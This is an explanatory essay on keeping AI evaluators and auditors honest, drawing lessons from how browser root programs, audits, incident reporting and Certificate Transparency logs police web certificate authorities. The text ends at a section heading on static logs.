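# Keeping AI evaluators and certifiers honest: lessons from web certificate authorities

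## What certifiers do, and why someone must check them

A certifier vouches that a product, a company or a website meets a standard. Underwriters Laboratories certifies toasters, and accounting firms certify company books. Certificate authorities (CAs) certify websites by issuing the digital certificates that browsers use to check that they have reached the right site. AI developers now turn to evaluators for a similar service. These are outside organisations that test an AI system or examine the developer's practices and report what they find. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), in October the company began giving a team from METR, a non-profit evaluator, access close to that of an employee. California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits compulsory, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all.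 No pressure* (2026).

People rely on certifiers because they cannot check for themselves. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many safety details of the most capable AI systems are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them, so developers could not solve this by publishing more. But people who cannot check a product usually cannot check its certifier either, for the same reasons. Someone who cannot tell whether a model would help to build a weapon also cannot tell whether the evaluator's test for that was any good. Shea Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, told the AI policy organisation Fathom for its *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that the companies hiring such firms "can't really tell who's legitimate and who can actually do the work."

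Browser makers have had to deal with bad certificate authorities (CAs) since 2011, and they have developed ways to detect them and stop trusting them. Whether these methods would suit AI evaluation depends first on how certifiers fail.

### Compromised, lax and deceitful certifiers

A compromised certifier may be honest and even careful, but an attacker has broken into its systems and issues approvals in its name. A lax certifier gives approvals after skipping checks or doing them badly. A deceitful certifier knowingly makes false public statements or hides its own breaches from its overseers.

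Each failure needs its own defence. Better security keeps attackers out but doesn't stop a certifier from lying. Clear standards and training prevent some laxness. To catch deceit, an overseer needs evidence that did not come from the certifier. Outsiders see the same thing in every case, a valid-looking approval on something that should not have one, and they learn the cause only later, if at all. Laxness can also turn into deceit, as when an auditor skips a measurement and then has to make up a number for the report.

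A dishonest client can also deceive an honest certifier. The certifier's share of the blame depends on how much it took on the client's word, and Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to make that reliance explicit. At the lower levels the auditor relies on information from the company, and it can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. Brundage and colleagues do not think the top two levels are feasible yet.

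### Who chooses and who pays

Market pressure makes certifiers lax even when nobody offers a bribe. The company that needs the certificate usually picks the certifier and pays the bill, and it wants its certificate soon and cheaply. If one certifier is strict, the company can try another. The people who would gain from strictness are not party to the contract. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues write in *Public vs Private Bodies* that an auditor who wants to be selected again has reason to be lenient if the audited company does the selecting, and reason to do good work if a public body does. These are idealised types drawn from the auditing literature. The best direct evidence comes from a field experiment on industrial pollution.

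Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat had required its most polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant in the experiment hired and paid a private firm to do the audit. The system had decent safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. Yet the price of an audit was often lower than the cost of taking the pollution readings, which suggests that auditors were not taking all of them.

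Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the market for half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, which they picked at random. For these plants:

- the scheme assigned an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it;
- a central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements;
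- an independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random sample of the readings, with a publicly known probability of 20%;
- in the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate these repeat visits showed them to be.

Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Duflo and colleagues write in their research summary that auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit for particulate matter, when the true figure was 59%. The new scheme cut false reports of compliance by 80%. The plants then polluted less, and the dirtiest plants made the largest reductions.

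Some audit firms worked under both arrangements, and they reported more truthfully where the plant had neither chosen nor paid them, so a few crooked auditors can't easily explain the difference. The experiment introduced its changes together, so Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each one contributed, and they warn that the results may not carry over to other industries. The repeat visits depended on a second team being able to measure the same chimney a couple of weeks later, but AI evaluations are harder to repeat. Brundage and colleagues report that many rely on unpublished prompts or particular settings, and that developers sometimes change a model while the evaluation is still running.

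AI developers can offer evaluators access to models as well as money. Philanthropy and payments from developers both fund evaluators, but even an evaluator that takes no fee needs access to the next model, and developers grant that access voluntarily. Brundage and colleagues see this as an implicit pressure to avoid findings that might put future access at risk.

In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on what would make evaluators inside AI companies credible. Under its conditions, developers should not own or govern the evaluators or have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings. These conditions are sensible, but the last one would probably not have fixed the problem in Gujarat, where a plant did not need to tie the fee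 to the result because it could hire a different auditor the next year. Paying evaluators through insurers, a regulator's fund or an industry levy would go further. Brundage and colleagues discuss all of these options but recommend none so far, because there is little evidence on how well they work.

### Accreditation, and who checks the top

The usual safeguard against unreliable certifiers is accreditation, a formal finding by a higher body that a certifier is competent and independent. The accreditor checks the certifier, which in turn checks the product or company.

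AI already has one such chain, for certifying organisations to ISO/IEC 42001. This international standard covers AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures by which an organisation governs its use or development of AI. In November 2025 the testing company DEKRA announced in *International AI Management System (AIMS) ISO/IEC 42001* (2025) that the American accreditor ANAB had accredited it to certify organisations to the standard. The British certifier BSI holds accreditations from the British and Dutch accreditors, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025). ANAB also requires such certifiers to meet ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), which sets requirements for certifiers of AI management systems. One clause, included in the Indian accreditor NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026),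 bars certifiers from selling their ISO/IEC 42001 clients consulting on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. This removes one conflict of interest, but the client still chooses and pays the certifier.

The certificate covers how an organisation manages AI, so a company could hold one and still release a dangerous model without the certifier having made any mistake. DEKRA's announcement presents certification as a way for customers to demonstrate "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", which a hurried buyer could mistake for a claim about the product.

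Accreditors check one another by sending teams of experts, an approach that IAF (2026) calls "confidence through peer evaluation". The Swiss government's explainer, SECO's *The accreditation network*, describes how they are organised. Most countries have a national accreditation body, and these bodies belong to regional groups. Above the groups, with nobody over it, is Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, formed by merging IAF with another global organisation. It had 103 full members before it began work in January 2026, according to ILAC's *A short History of the Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*.

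Peers understand the work and have some reason to care about quality, because they have agreed to accept one another's results. But they also have reasons to be lenient: they take turns evaluating one another, and expelling a member would cast doubt on certificates that companies in many countries depend on. In the AI field, *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) drew on interviews with 15 professionals and experts and found support for accreditation but disagreement over which body should offer it.

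### How web certificates work

On the web, the makers of browsers and operating systems make the final decision about which CAs their software trusts, through what they call root programs.

A web certificate is a small file. The US government explainer *Certificates* lists its contents as one or more domain names, a public key, an expiry date and other technical details, the signature of a certificate authority (CA) and, optionally, the name of the organisation that owns the domain. The public key is a number that matches a private key kept secret on the website's server. During a connection, the server proves that it holds the private key, and the CA's signature ties the public key to the domain name. Without the signature, an attacker on the same network could offer the browser their own key and pose as the website.

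Before signing, the CA has to check that the applicant controls the domain. Let's Encrypt's *How It Works* describes how one CA does this automatically. The CA might ask the applicant's software to put a file at a particular place on the website, and then it looks for the file from several points on the internet. It uses several points because this check cannot rely on the encryption that the certificate will later provide. An attacker who controls one network route might fake the answer there, but faking it on every route is much harder. A basic certificate of this kind shows only that the applicant controls the domain, so a fraudster who registers a domain can get a valid certificate for it.

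The browser does not keep a list of every website's key. It keeps a list of root certificates, the top-level certificates of the CAs it trusts. Industry rules bar CAs from signing website certificates directly with a root, so a CA uses its root to sign an intermediate certificate and uses the intermediate to sign the website's. The browser works back up this chain:

1. It checks that the website's certificate names the domain that the user asked for.
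2. It checks the signature on that certificate with the intermediate's public key.
3. It checks the signature on the intermediate with the root's public key.
4. It checks that the root is on its list.

This procedure, which *How to Measure TLS, X.509 Certificates, and Web PKI* (2024) calls path validation, has a gap that explains much of the trouble with CAs. The browser checks whether a trusted CA vouches for the certificate, but not whether the website's owner ever dealt with that CA. Any CA in a valid chain "can issue a trustworthy certificate for any service" (*Do CAA, CT, and DANE Interlink in Certificate Deployments?*, 2024). Even if a bank buys its certificate from a careful CA, a careless one can still issue a certificate in the bank's name that browsers will accept.

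For this reason, the US government explainer says an agency gains no security from an internal policy that merely limits which CAs it uses. An attacker will go to a different one. A domain owner can publish a list of permitted CAs in the domain name system, but the CAs are the ones who check it, so a compromised or dishonest CA can ignore it. Owners therefore also monitor public certificate logs to find out afterward which CAs have issued certificates for their domains.

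The gap makes the payment problem worse. Website owners pay commercial CAs, and a certificate from a lenient CA works as well in the browser as one from a strict CA, even though the lenient CA puts every site on the web at risk.

### Who evaluates AI at the end of 2026

Several kinds of organisation evaluate AI systems, and they deliver quite different things. AI evaluation has no single gatekeeper like the browser.

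| Kind of evaluator | Examples | What it issues |
|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | UK AI Security Institute, US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Findings, partly unpublished |
| Non-profit evaluators | METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio | Findings and judgements of risk |
| Benchmark operators | Epoch AI, LMArena | Scores and rankings |
| Commercial evaluators and auditors | Accenture, Booz Allen, BABL AI | Mostly findings; a formal verdict where the client orders an audit against set criteria |
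| ISO certifiers | BSI, DEKRA | Pass or fail, on the management system |

At the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating the safety of the most advanced AI systems. Apollo Research had perhaps 15 to 20 staff, and the UK institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Money is now arriving quickly. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for this work. It also acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what evaluators inside a company should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds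 Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but judged that the arrangement gave them less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September.

Of the groups in the table, only the ISO certifiers normally issue a pass or fail, and theirs is not about a model. The others' output typically looks more like METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which gives a mixed judgement and no certificate. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Anthropic also had the right to redact non-public information. In a companion piece, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that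 Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

There are good reasons to report this way. Evaluators do not agree on what counts as a dangerous capability, and Brundage and colleagues found that when evaluators do apply a pass mark, it is often implicit. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that she has to help every client define what "good" means. Calling a model "safe" under those conditions would claim more than the tests can support.

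But a finding is harder to police than a certificate. A browser can refuse a certificate, and an accreditor can suspend a certifier. If an evaluator is found to have been careless, its old reports stay in circulation, and developers can keep quoting the favourable parts. Brundage and colleagues want governments to set up an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the non-profit board that oversees American accounting firms. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that the White House would rather the industry found ways to police itself. For now, developers mostly choose their own evaluators.

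## How browsers decide which certificate authorities to trust

Mozilla, Google, Apple and Microsoft run the main root programs. A commercial certificate authority (CA) needs all four to trust it, since few customers would buy a certificate that brings up a warning in Chrome or on an iPhone. The programs share the Common CA Database (CCADB), where CAs file their certificates, audit reports and policy documents, and a set of industry rules that CAs must meet, the Baseline Requirements. Mozilla set up the database and introduced public reviews of CAs, and Google credited it for this work when planning a separate program for Chrome.

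### Applying for trust

A new CA generates its root key in a ceremony that an auditor witnesses. Audits must cover the key from that day on, even before any browser trusts it. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires a CA to have at least one complete audit before it applies and a key no more than five years old. Mozilla has applied the same age limit since July 2026. The CA also publishes a practice statement, which describes how it checks applicants, protects its keys and revokes certificates. Mozilla wants CAs to remove words like "promptly" and "periodically" from these statements by July 2027 wherever they could reasonably give a number.

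The application then goes to a public mailing list for six weeks of discussion, according to Mozilla's wiki. Meanwhile, a reviewer checks the CA's documents, audits, past incidents and public certificate records. The reviewer can be a community member rather than Mozilla staff, according to Mozilla's *CA/Application Verification*. The discussion is not binding, and each root program makes its own decision on its own timetable, according to CCADB.

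Applicants can wait a long time before anyone discusses their requests. Mozilla (2025) reported 29 pending requests in March 2025, and 28 of them were still in the first two stages, in which staff receive a request and verify its information.

Meeting every rule does not entitle a CA to a place on a browser's list of trusted CAs. Google asks whether a root certificate brings Chrome's users more value than risk, and it looks for evidence that websites use the CA. Usage matters because any trusted CA can vouch for any website, so one with a handful of customers is as dangerous when it fails as one with millions. From September 2027, Google will limit each CA to two root certificates.

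### Yearly audits

Every CA needs a full audit at least once a year, with no gap between audit periods. It can choose between two schemes. The first, WebTrust, comes from the accounting profession, and CPA Canada, the Canadian accountants' body, lists the firms that may carry out WebTrust audits. The second uses criteria written by ETSI, a European standards organisation, and its auditors must belong to a council of accredited certifiers.

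The CA hires and pays the auditor, much as the polluting plants in Gujarat did. But the root programs do not have to accept the audit. Mozilla requires each report to name the lead auditor and describe the team's qualifications. If Mozilla finds an audit inadequate, it can make the CA pay for another one and insist on a different auditor.

That power is of limited use if Mozilla cannot see what the auditor did. For audit periods starting in July 2027 or later, Mozilla will require a second, confidential report that describes the auditor's tests, the evidence and the results. CAs will have to provide it within 30 days of a request and may black out only details that would endanger their security. Mozilla should then be able to tell a thorough audit from a perfunctory one, though the public still won't be able to.

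### Public incident reports

Between audits, root programs rely on CAs to report their own failures. Any breach of the rules counts as an incident, and the CA must disclose it "regardless of perceived impact", in Google's words, on Mozilla's public bug tracker, Bugzilla. The standard report gives a timeline, the affected certificates, the root causes and the fixes, with a due date for each fix. Anyone can post questions, and the CA must keep answering until the incident is resolved.

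Many of these incidents harm nobody. In a 2026 report on Mozilla Bugzilla, the Spanish CA Firmaprofesional disclosed seven intermediate certificates whose listed purposes broke a new Chrome rule. None of the seven had issued a website certificate. Firmaprofesional still had to identify each one, describe how it had searched for others and say whether it had stopped issuing certificates.

Other reports concern which organizations browsers trust. The Japanese CA SECOM used one of its roots to sign another of its CA certificates. A different company already operated intermediates under that second certificate. According to SECOM's report on Mozilla Bugzilla, Chrome's root program replied in August 2026 that SECOM had, by doing this, added the company's intermediates to Chrome's list without permission. SECOM had known that it needed approval in a similar case but had not applied the rule here.

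The most contentious deadlines concern revocation, the cancelling of a certificate before it expires. For some faults, the Baseline Requirements require a CA to revoke the certificate within 24 hours. Revocation can take a customer's website offline if the customer has not replaced the certificate, so a CA has a commercial reason to delay. A CA that misses the deadline must file a second incident report about the delay. Mozilla grants no exceptions, and it warns that it may remove a CA with repeated, poorly justified delays from its list of trusted CAs.

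Self-reporting works better against carelessness than against deceit, because a dishonest CA can leave things out of its reports. But the public tracker lets a root program see whether a CA keeps making the same mistake and whether it carried out the fixes it promised last time.

### Sanctions

A root program can respond to an incident by asking the CA for a plan with milestones or for an extra audit. If it loses confidence in the CA, it can reject certificates issued after a set date and accept older ones until they expire. It can also remove the root immediately, which protects users fastest but triggers a warning on every website that still depends on that root.

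Chrome enforces a cut-off date using the timestamp from a public certificate log, because a CA could backdate the certificate itself. Google's *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* set such a date for CAs that Google had lost confidence in. Chrome continued to trust their certificates with timestamps up to July 31, 2025, but did not trust later ones by default.

Trust can also end without misconduct. Mozilla and Google both phase out root keys after 15 years. A company that buys a trusted CA does not automatically inherit its standing. Google can demand a new application, and Mozilla holds a public discussion if it thinks the sale increases the risk. Mozilla may also remove a certificate "at any time and for any reason".

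### The CA/Browser Forum and certificate lifetimes

CAs and browser makers write the Baseline Requirements together in the CA/Browser Forum. The Forum's *Bylaws* describe it as a voluntary gathering with no corporate status or regulatory powers. A ballot passes only if two-thirds of the voting CAs and 50% plus one of the voting browser makers and other software suppliers support it, not counting abstentions. Because both groups must approve, either can block a change.

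Browser makers have more power than the Forum's formal balance suggests. The Forum's rules bind CAs only because root programs make compliance a condition of trust, and a browser maker that loses a vote can put the same rule in its own policy. Browser makers reduced the maximum lifetime of a certificate to about a year this way.

In 2019 a certificate could last 825 days, and a CA could issue it using a check of who controlled the domain that was itself up to 825 days old. If CAs had been doing a check wrongly, the effects could last four and a half years. Ryan Sleevi of Google proposed roughly halving both periods in the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019), usually called SC22. Browsers can enforce an expiry date without contacting another service, but he argued that they could not rely on revocation at the scale of the web, because the services for checking whether a certificate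 has been revoked are slow and intrusive.

All seven voters on the browser side supported Ballot SC22, a proposal to reduce certificate lifetimes. Among the certificate authorities, 11 voted yes, 20 voted no and two abstained, leaving the ballot far short of the two-thirds it needed. Helme points out in *Ballot SC22 reduce certificate lifetimes* that this was the second failure, after a similar ballot in 2017.

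In *Ballot SC22*, Bailey (2019) explained why the CA Entrust voted no. He called the security problems hypothetical and complained that nobody had produced a full analysis of the benefits. He also cited a survey by another CA, DigiCert, in which 81% of 545 responding customers opposed the ballot and 70% used no automation to replace certificates. Customers without automation would have had to install certificates by hand twice as often. But the survey did not cover visitors to these customers' websites, who bear the risk from a bad certificate.

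Six months later Apple imposed the limit by itself, announcing at the Forum's February 2020 meeting that Safari would reject any certificate issued from September 1 with a lifetime of more than 398 days. A CA that issued one might also have its root removed from Apple's operating systems, according to Entrust's *Apple announces 398 day maximum certificate lifetime* (2020). That May, Santoni (2020), in *Upcoming limits on trusted certificates*, asked Apple to put in writing that longer certificates would violate its root policy, since nobody could infer this from the published announcement. CAs had to work out the rule and its penalty from a meeting, a short support page and a mailing list.

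Apple had no authority over Chrome or Firefox, but its limit in Safari became the limit for nearly everyone because a website owner uses one certificate for all visitors.

The next reduction in the maximum certificate lifetime went through the CA/Browser Forum. In *Voting Period Begins*, Wilson (2025) proposed ballot SC-081v3 on Apple's behalf, to cut the maximum in steps from 398 days to 47. Google, Mozilla and the CA Sectigo endorsed it. By 2029, CAs will also have to repeat their domain checks every 10 days. The CA SSL.com has issued 198-day certificates since March 2026, and its *398-Day Browser Limit for SSL/TLS Certificates Begins September 1, 2020* gives the dates of the next two steps.

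| Maximum lifetime | For certificates issued from | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 825 days | March 2018 | The Forum |
| 398 days | September 2020 | Apple, after the failed ballot |
| 200 days | March 2026 | The Forum, in SC-081v3 |
| 100 days | March 2027 | The Forum, in SC-081v3 |
| 47 days | March 2029 | The Forum, in SC-081v3 |

*Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC-081v3* (Zacharopoulos, 2025) lists 25 CAs voting yes this time, none voting no and five abstaining. At least six of the CAs in favour, including GoDaddy and GlobalSign, had voted against SC22, even though the new limit was far stricter. Some may have changed their minds as automation spread, and the gradual schedule gave customers time to adapt. But every CA also knew from 2020 that browsers could impose a limit after CAs had voted it down, so the results don't show how many supported the new limit and how many just thought it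 was inevitable.

### Chrome's decision on P-256 keys

In the latest unilateral decision, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced on December 3, 2026 that from March 15, 2027 Chrome intends to stop trusting CA keys based on P-256, one of the most common kinds of cryptographic key on the web. Chrome will show a full-page warning on any website whose certificate depends on such a CA key. The decision concerns a technology, and the affected CAs need not have done anything wrong.

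In *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, Hurst (2026) found that about one in four unexpired web certificates were issued under an affected CA. Nearly all of them will expire before the deadline, so most website owners will get a suitable replacement at their next renewal without noticing. Google could hardly have made this change in three months in 2019, when certificates could last 825 days.

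Google did not put the change to a Forum ballot, and Mozilla's policy still permits P-256 keys. *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of 'break' circulate* (Martin, 2026) reported that Google did not explain why it had singled out P-256. The day before, US security agencies had warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Google may have good reason to keep quiet, since details of a weakness could help attackers, but CAs and website owners have to carry out the decision without being able to examine the reasons for it.

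### Who checks the browsers

The formal checks on root programs are limited. Mozilla consults the public before it changes its policy and publicises removals for misconduct. A CA can appeal against a decision, but only to a committee of Firefox's own technical leaders. Mozilla also says it is "under no obligation" to explain its decisions about which CAs to include. Google likewise reserves the right to take protective measures at its "sole discretion".

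Competition between browsers restrains them somewhat, but it mostly protects CAs. If one browser removes a large CA and the others do not, its users see warnings on websites that work elsewhere, and some will switch. A browser that keeps a lax CA does not lose users this way, because users rarely notice when someone intercepts their traffic. At the same time, any of the four large programs can tighten the rules for the whole web, but none can loosen them for the others.

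Few organisations have this power. Seven voted on the browser side in 2019 and four in 2025: Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, all American. Their decisions also affect more than browsing. Some organisations used web certificates to identify their own machines to one another's servers, but Google's rules now limit trusted CAs' certificates to identifying websites. DigiCert's *CA/Browser Forum 11-20-2025* (2025) reported that all public CAs had announced an end to the other use "because of the importance of the Chrome Root Program". Affected organisations must find another supplier or run a private CA, even if they never used these certificates with Chrome.

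Google has a further conflict of interest because it owns a CA, Google Trust Services, which competes with companies that Chrome's root program can remove. The Forum requires a company that qualifies as both a CA and a browser maker to choose one category, and its affiliates do not vote, so Google cannot vote on both sides. However, the Forum has no say over how Chrome treats Google's own CA. The P-256 decision does not seem to favour that CA. Cyber Security News Report's *Chrome will distrust P-256 CA keys on March 15, 2027* (2026) notes that Google Trust Services now discourages customers from using certificates under one of its own roots. A more plausible advantage is early knowledge of what Chrome will require, which competitors would find hard to detect.

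### The dispute over Article 45

The European Union tried to limit this power by law. Its 2014 eIDAS regulation, on electronic identification and trust services, created the qualified website authentication certificate (QWAC). A QWAC contains the verified legal identity of the website's owner, and a national authority supervises the CA that issues it. Browsers gave these certificates no special treatment. In 2021 the European Commission proposed changing Article 45 of the regulation to require browsers to recognise QWACs and display the owner's identity.

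The European Commission argued that people should be able to see who is behind a website, which a basic certificate does not tell them. The certificate authorities (CAs) that issue qualified website authentication certificates (QWACs) are already audited and answer to a public authority. European CAs that supported the proposal objected that a few foreign companies could exclude a business that had met every legal requirement.

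In November 2023, hundreds of security researchers signed an open letter opposing the near-final text. They objected less to showing identities than to requiring browsers to trust the keys of any CA that any member state approved. Browsers could not withdraw that trust without the state's agreement. A government that controlled or pressured one such CA could then have it issue false certificates and use them to intercept traffic across the whole Union. The draft also barred browsers from adding security requirements beyond the European standards, which the researchers feared would rule out protections such as mandatory public logging.

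The Commission denied that the law would enable interception. In a statement accompanying the final agreement, it said browsers had to support QWACs only to display a website owner's identity, and would keep their own methods for setting up encrypted connections.

The final text, Regulation (EU) 2024/1183, is less clear than that statement. Article 45 still requires browsers to recognise QWACs and forbids mandatory requirements beyond those in the regulation. A recital in the explanatory preamble preserves browser makers' freedom to decide how to secure domains and encrypt traffic. Under EU law, a recital can guide the reading of an article but cannot override it. Browsers can reconcile the two by using their own root lists for encryption and the EU's lists only to display identities. ETSI has specified a version of this in which a website presents an ordinary certificate for the connection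 and a separate QWAC for the owner's name.

Under a new Article 45a, a browser maker with substantiated concerns about a security breach or loss of integrity involving a QWAC can act against that certificate at once. It must notify the Commission, the national supervisor, the CA and the certificate's owner in writing. The supervisor then investigates and, if it leaves the certificate's qualified status in place, asks the browser maker to end its measures. This gives CAs a review by a public authority, which the root programs do not offer. But the same authority supervised the CA, so a finding against the CA may reflect badly on the authority's own work.

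## Certificate Transparency, the public log of web certificates

Certificate Transparency (CT) is a system of public logs that record the certificates browsers rely on. Before CT, a certificate authority (CA) could issue a false certificate for a bank's domain and the bank might never find out, because only the people under attack would receive it. *SoK* (2023), a survey of transparency logs, traces CT to incidents like the 2011 break-in at the Dutch CA DigiNotar, where attackers obtained hundreds of false certificates.

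Three Google engineers published the design of Certificate Transparency in *RFC 6962* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013). A CA can still issue a false certificate, but the certificate is useless unless someone also publishes it, which gives the domain's owner a chance to notice.

### How a certificate enters a log

A log is a server that keeps a growing list of certificates and never removes any. Anyone can submit a certificate to a log, but usually the CA does it while issuing the certificate:

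1. The CA checks that the applicant controls the domain, as it would without CT.
2. It signs a precertificate, which has the same contents as the planned certificate plus a marker that makes browsers reject it.
3. It sends the precertificate to several logs, together with the CA certificates above it in the chain.
4. Each log checks that the chain leads to a root certificate on its list and returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT).
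5. The CA copies the SCTs into the final certificate, signs it and hands it to the website's owner.
6. Each log adds the new entry to its public list within a fixed period, the maximum merge delay, which is usually 24 hours.

An SCT contains the log's identity, the time and a signature covering the time and the contents of the certificate. It commits the log's operator to publishing the entry. If the entry never appears, anyone who holds the SCT can prove that the operator broke the commitment.

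Some of the rules stop CAs from avoiding blame. Signing a false precertificate counts as issuing a false certificate, so a CA cannot excuse it as a draft. The log must store the whole chain, because otherwise a CA could submit only part of it and hide who was responsible. Requiring the chain to end in a known root also keeps people from flooding the log with junk.

The merge delay lets a log respond to the CA immediately and update its list later, but this means an attacker can use a false certificate for up to a day before anyone can find it in the log.

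### Proving what is in the log

Users of a log need to know that a certificate is in it and that the operator has not quietly removed or changed older entries. Downloading billions of entries for every check would be impractical, so logs arrange their entries in a Merkle tree. The tree uses a hash function, SHA-256, which turns any input into a 32-byte value. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same value.

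Suppose a log holds seven certificates. The log hashes each one to get the values h1 to h7. It then hashes these values in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one value, the root, is left. The seventh value has no partner in the first round of pairing, so the log pairs it in the second.

```
                  root
               /        \
          h1234          h567
         /     \        /    \
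      h12      h34    h56     h7
     /   \    /   \   /  \
    h1   h2  h3   h4 h5   h6
```

Here h34 is H(h3, h4), the hash of h3 and h4 together. In practice, the log adds one prefix when it hashes a certificate and another when it hashes a pair of hashes, so nobody can pass off a pair as a certificate. The operator regularly signs the root along with the time and the number of entries. This signed tree head commits the operator to the exact list, since changing any certificate would change the root.

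An inclusion proof shows that a certificate is in the tree. For certificate 4, the operator supplies h3, h12 and h567. The person checking then does the following:

1. Hash certificate 4 to get h4.
2. Compute H(h3, h4) to get h34.
3. Compute H(h12, h34) to get h1234.
4. Compute H(h1234, h567) and compare the result with the root in the signed tree head.

If the two match, the certificate is in the log. The check used three hashes from the operator and none of the other six certificates.

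An inclusion proof for a log with one billion entries needs about 30 hashes, because the tree has about 30 levels (2^30 is about one billion). At 32 bytes each, the hashes take up about 960 bytes. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash. The whole log would take up about 6 terabytes at the average of 5.93 KB per record that *Certificate Transparency in the Wild* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2019) measured.

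A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log still begins with everything in an older one. Suppose someone saved the tree head when the log held four certificates and the root was h1234. The log now holds seven, and the operator supplies only h567. Hashing the saved h1234 with h567 should give the new root. If the operator had altered certificate 2 in the meantime, the new tree would contain a different value in place of h1234, and the operator could not find an h567 that gave the new root when hashed with the saved h1234.

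Checking an older version takes a little more work when it does not match a whole branch of the tree. When the log held three certificates, its root was H(h12, h3). The operator supplies h3, h4, h12 and h567. The checker recomputes the old root from h12 and h3, then hashes h3 and h4 together to get h34, and combines that with h12 and then h567 to get the new root. Even for a log with a billion entries, a consistency proof needs at most 31 hashes.

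### Who does what

| Role | Task | Who can notice a failure |
|---|---|---|
| CA | Issues certificates and submits them to logs | The domain owner, usually through a monitor |
| Log operator | Publishes every certificate for which it has signed an SCT, and removes nothing | Anyone with an SCT or tree head that does not match the log |
| Monitor | Reads new entries, checks the tree and alerts domain owners | Someone who compares several monitors |
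| Domain owner | Recognises certificates that it did not request | Other people who read the logs, in some cases |
| Browser | Rejects certificates without enough SCTs | Anyone who tests it with an unlogged certificate |

A monitor downloads all the entries behind a signed tree head, rebuilds the tree and confirms it gets the same root. When the tree head changes, the monitor fetches the new entries and checks again. It also looks for domain names its customers care about.

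One organisation can have several of these roles. CAs run most of the logs, according to *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (McPherrin, 2025), and Google operates a browser, logs and a CA. In most certification systems, letting certifiers keep the record of their own work would be a serious conflict of interest. The conflict matters less here because outsiders can check a log's proofs. McPherrin notes that a log operator, unlike a CA, needs no formal audit because observers can verify the log's availability and correctness themselves.

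### Why a dishonest CA cannot simply stay out of the logs

If logging were voluntary, a CA that issued false certificates would leave them out of the log. Browsers therefore refuse certificates without SCTs. To impersonate a website in Chrome, an attacker needs a logged certificate, which leaves evidence that the website's owner can find.

Browsers took years to adopt the logging requirement. Chrome began in 2015 with certificates that also verify the identity of the company behind a website, then extended the rule to all publicly trusted certificates issued after April 30, 2018 (Google, *Certificate Transparency*). Safari followed for certificates issued after October 15 of that year (Spann and Basile, 2018, *Apple Program Updates*). Firefox did not enforce logging on desktop computers until version 135 in February 2025 (Keeler, 2025, *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox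 on desktop platforms*). Until then, most certificates that Firefox users saw were probably logged anyway, because websites needed their certificates to work in Chrome. But an attacker who targeted only Firefox users could still use an unlogged certificate.

Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires SCTs from two logs for certificates valid for up to 180 days, and from three for longer-lived ones. At least two of the logs must have different operators. Google also used to require that one of the logs be its own, but it dropped this condition in Chrome 100, according to *Chrome CT Policy Update*. Chrome stops enforcing CT if it hasn't received a new list of approved logs for 70 days. This exception prevents outdated copies of Chrome from rejecting certificates that rely on newer logs, but it leaves people with old software less protected.

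For a long time, CAs could still issue unlogged certificates for uses outside browsers. Chrome's root program now requires them to log all their website certificates. DigiCert gives June 15, 2026 as the deadline.

The system also depends on domain owners knowing which certificates they requested. A false certificate can be technically valid, so neither the log nor the browser can detect it. *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (2017) points out that a log's misbehaviour can leave cryptographic proof, while a suspicious certificate does not by itself prove that a CA did wrong. The bank has to check the log entry and confirm that it never requested the certificate. It has a strong reason to complain, because the certificate lets someone impersonate it. An AI developer also knows which evaluations it ordered, but it may benefit from a lax one and so have less reason to complain.

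Anyone can read the logs. Investigators used them to find unauthorised certificates from Symantec, then one of the largest CAs, and these findings helped browser makers build their case against it.

### The move to static logs

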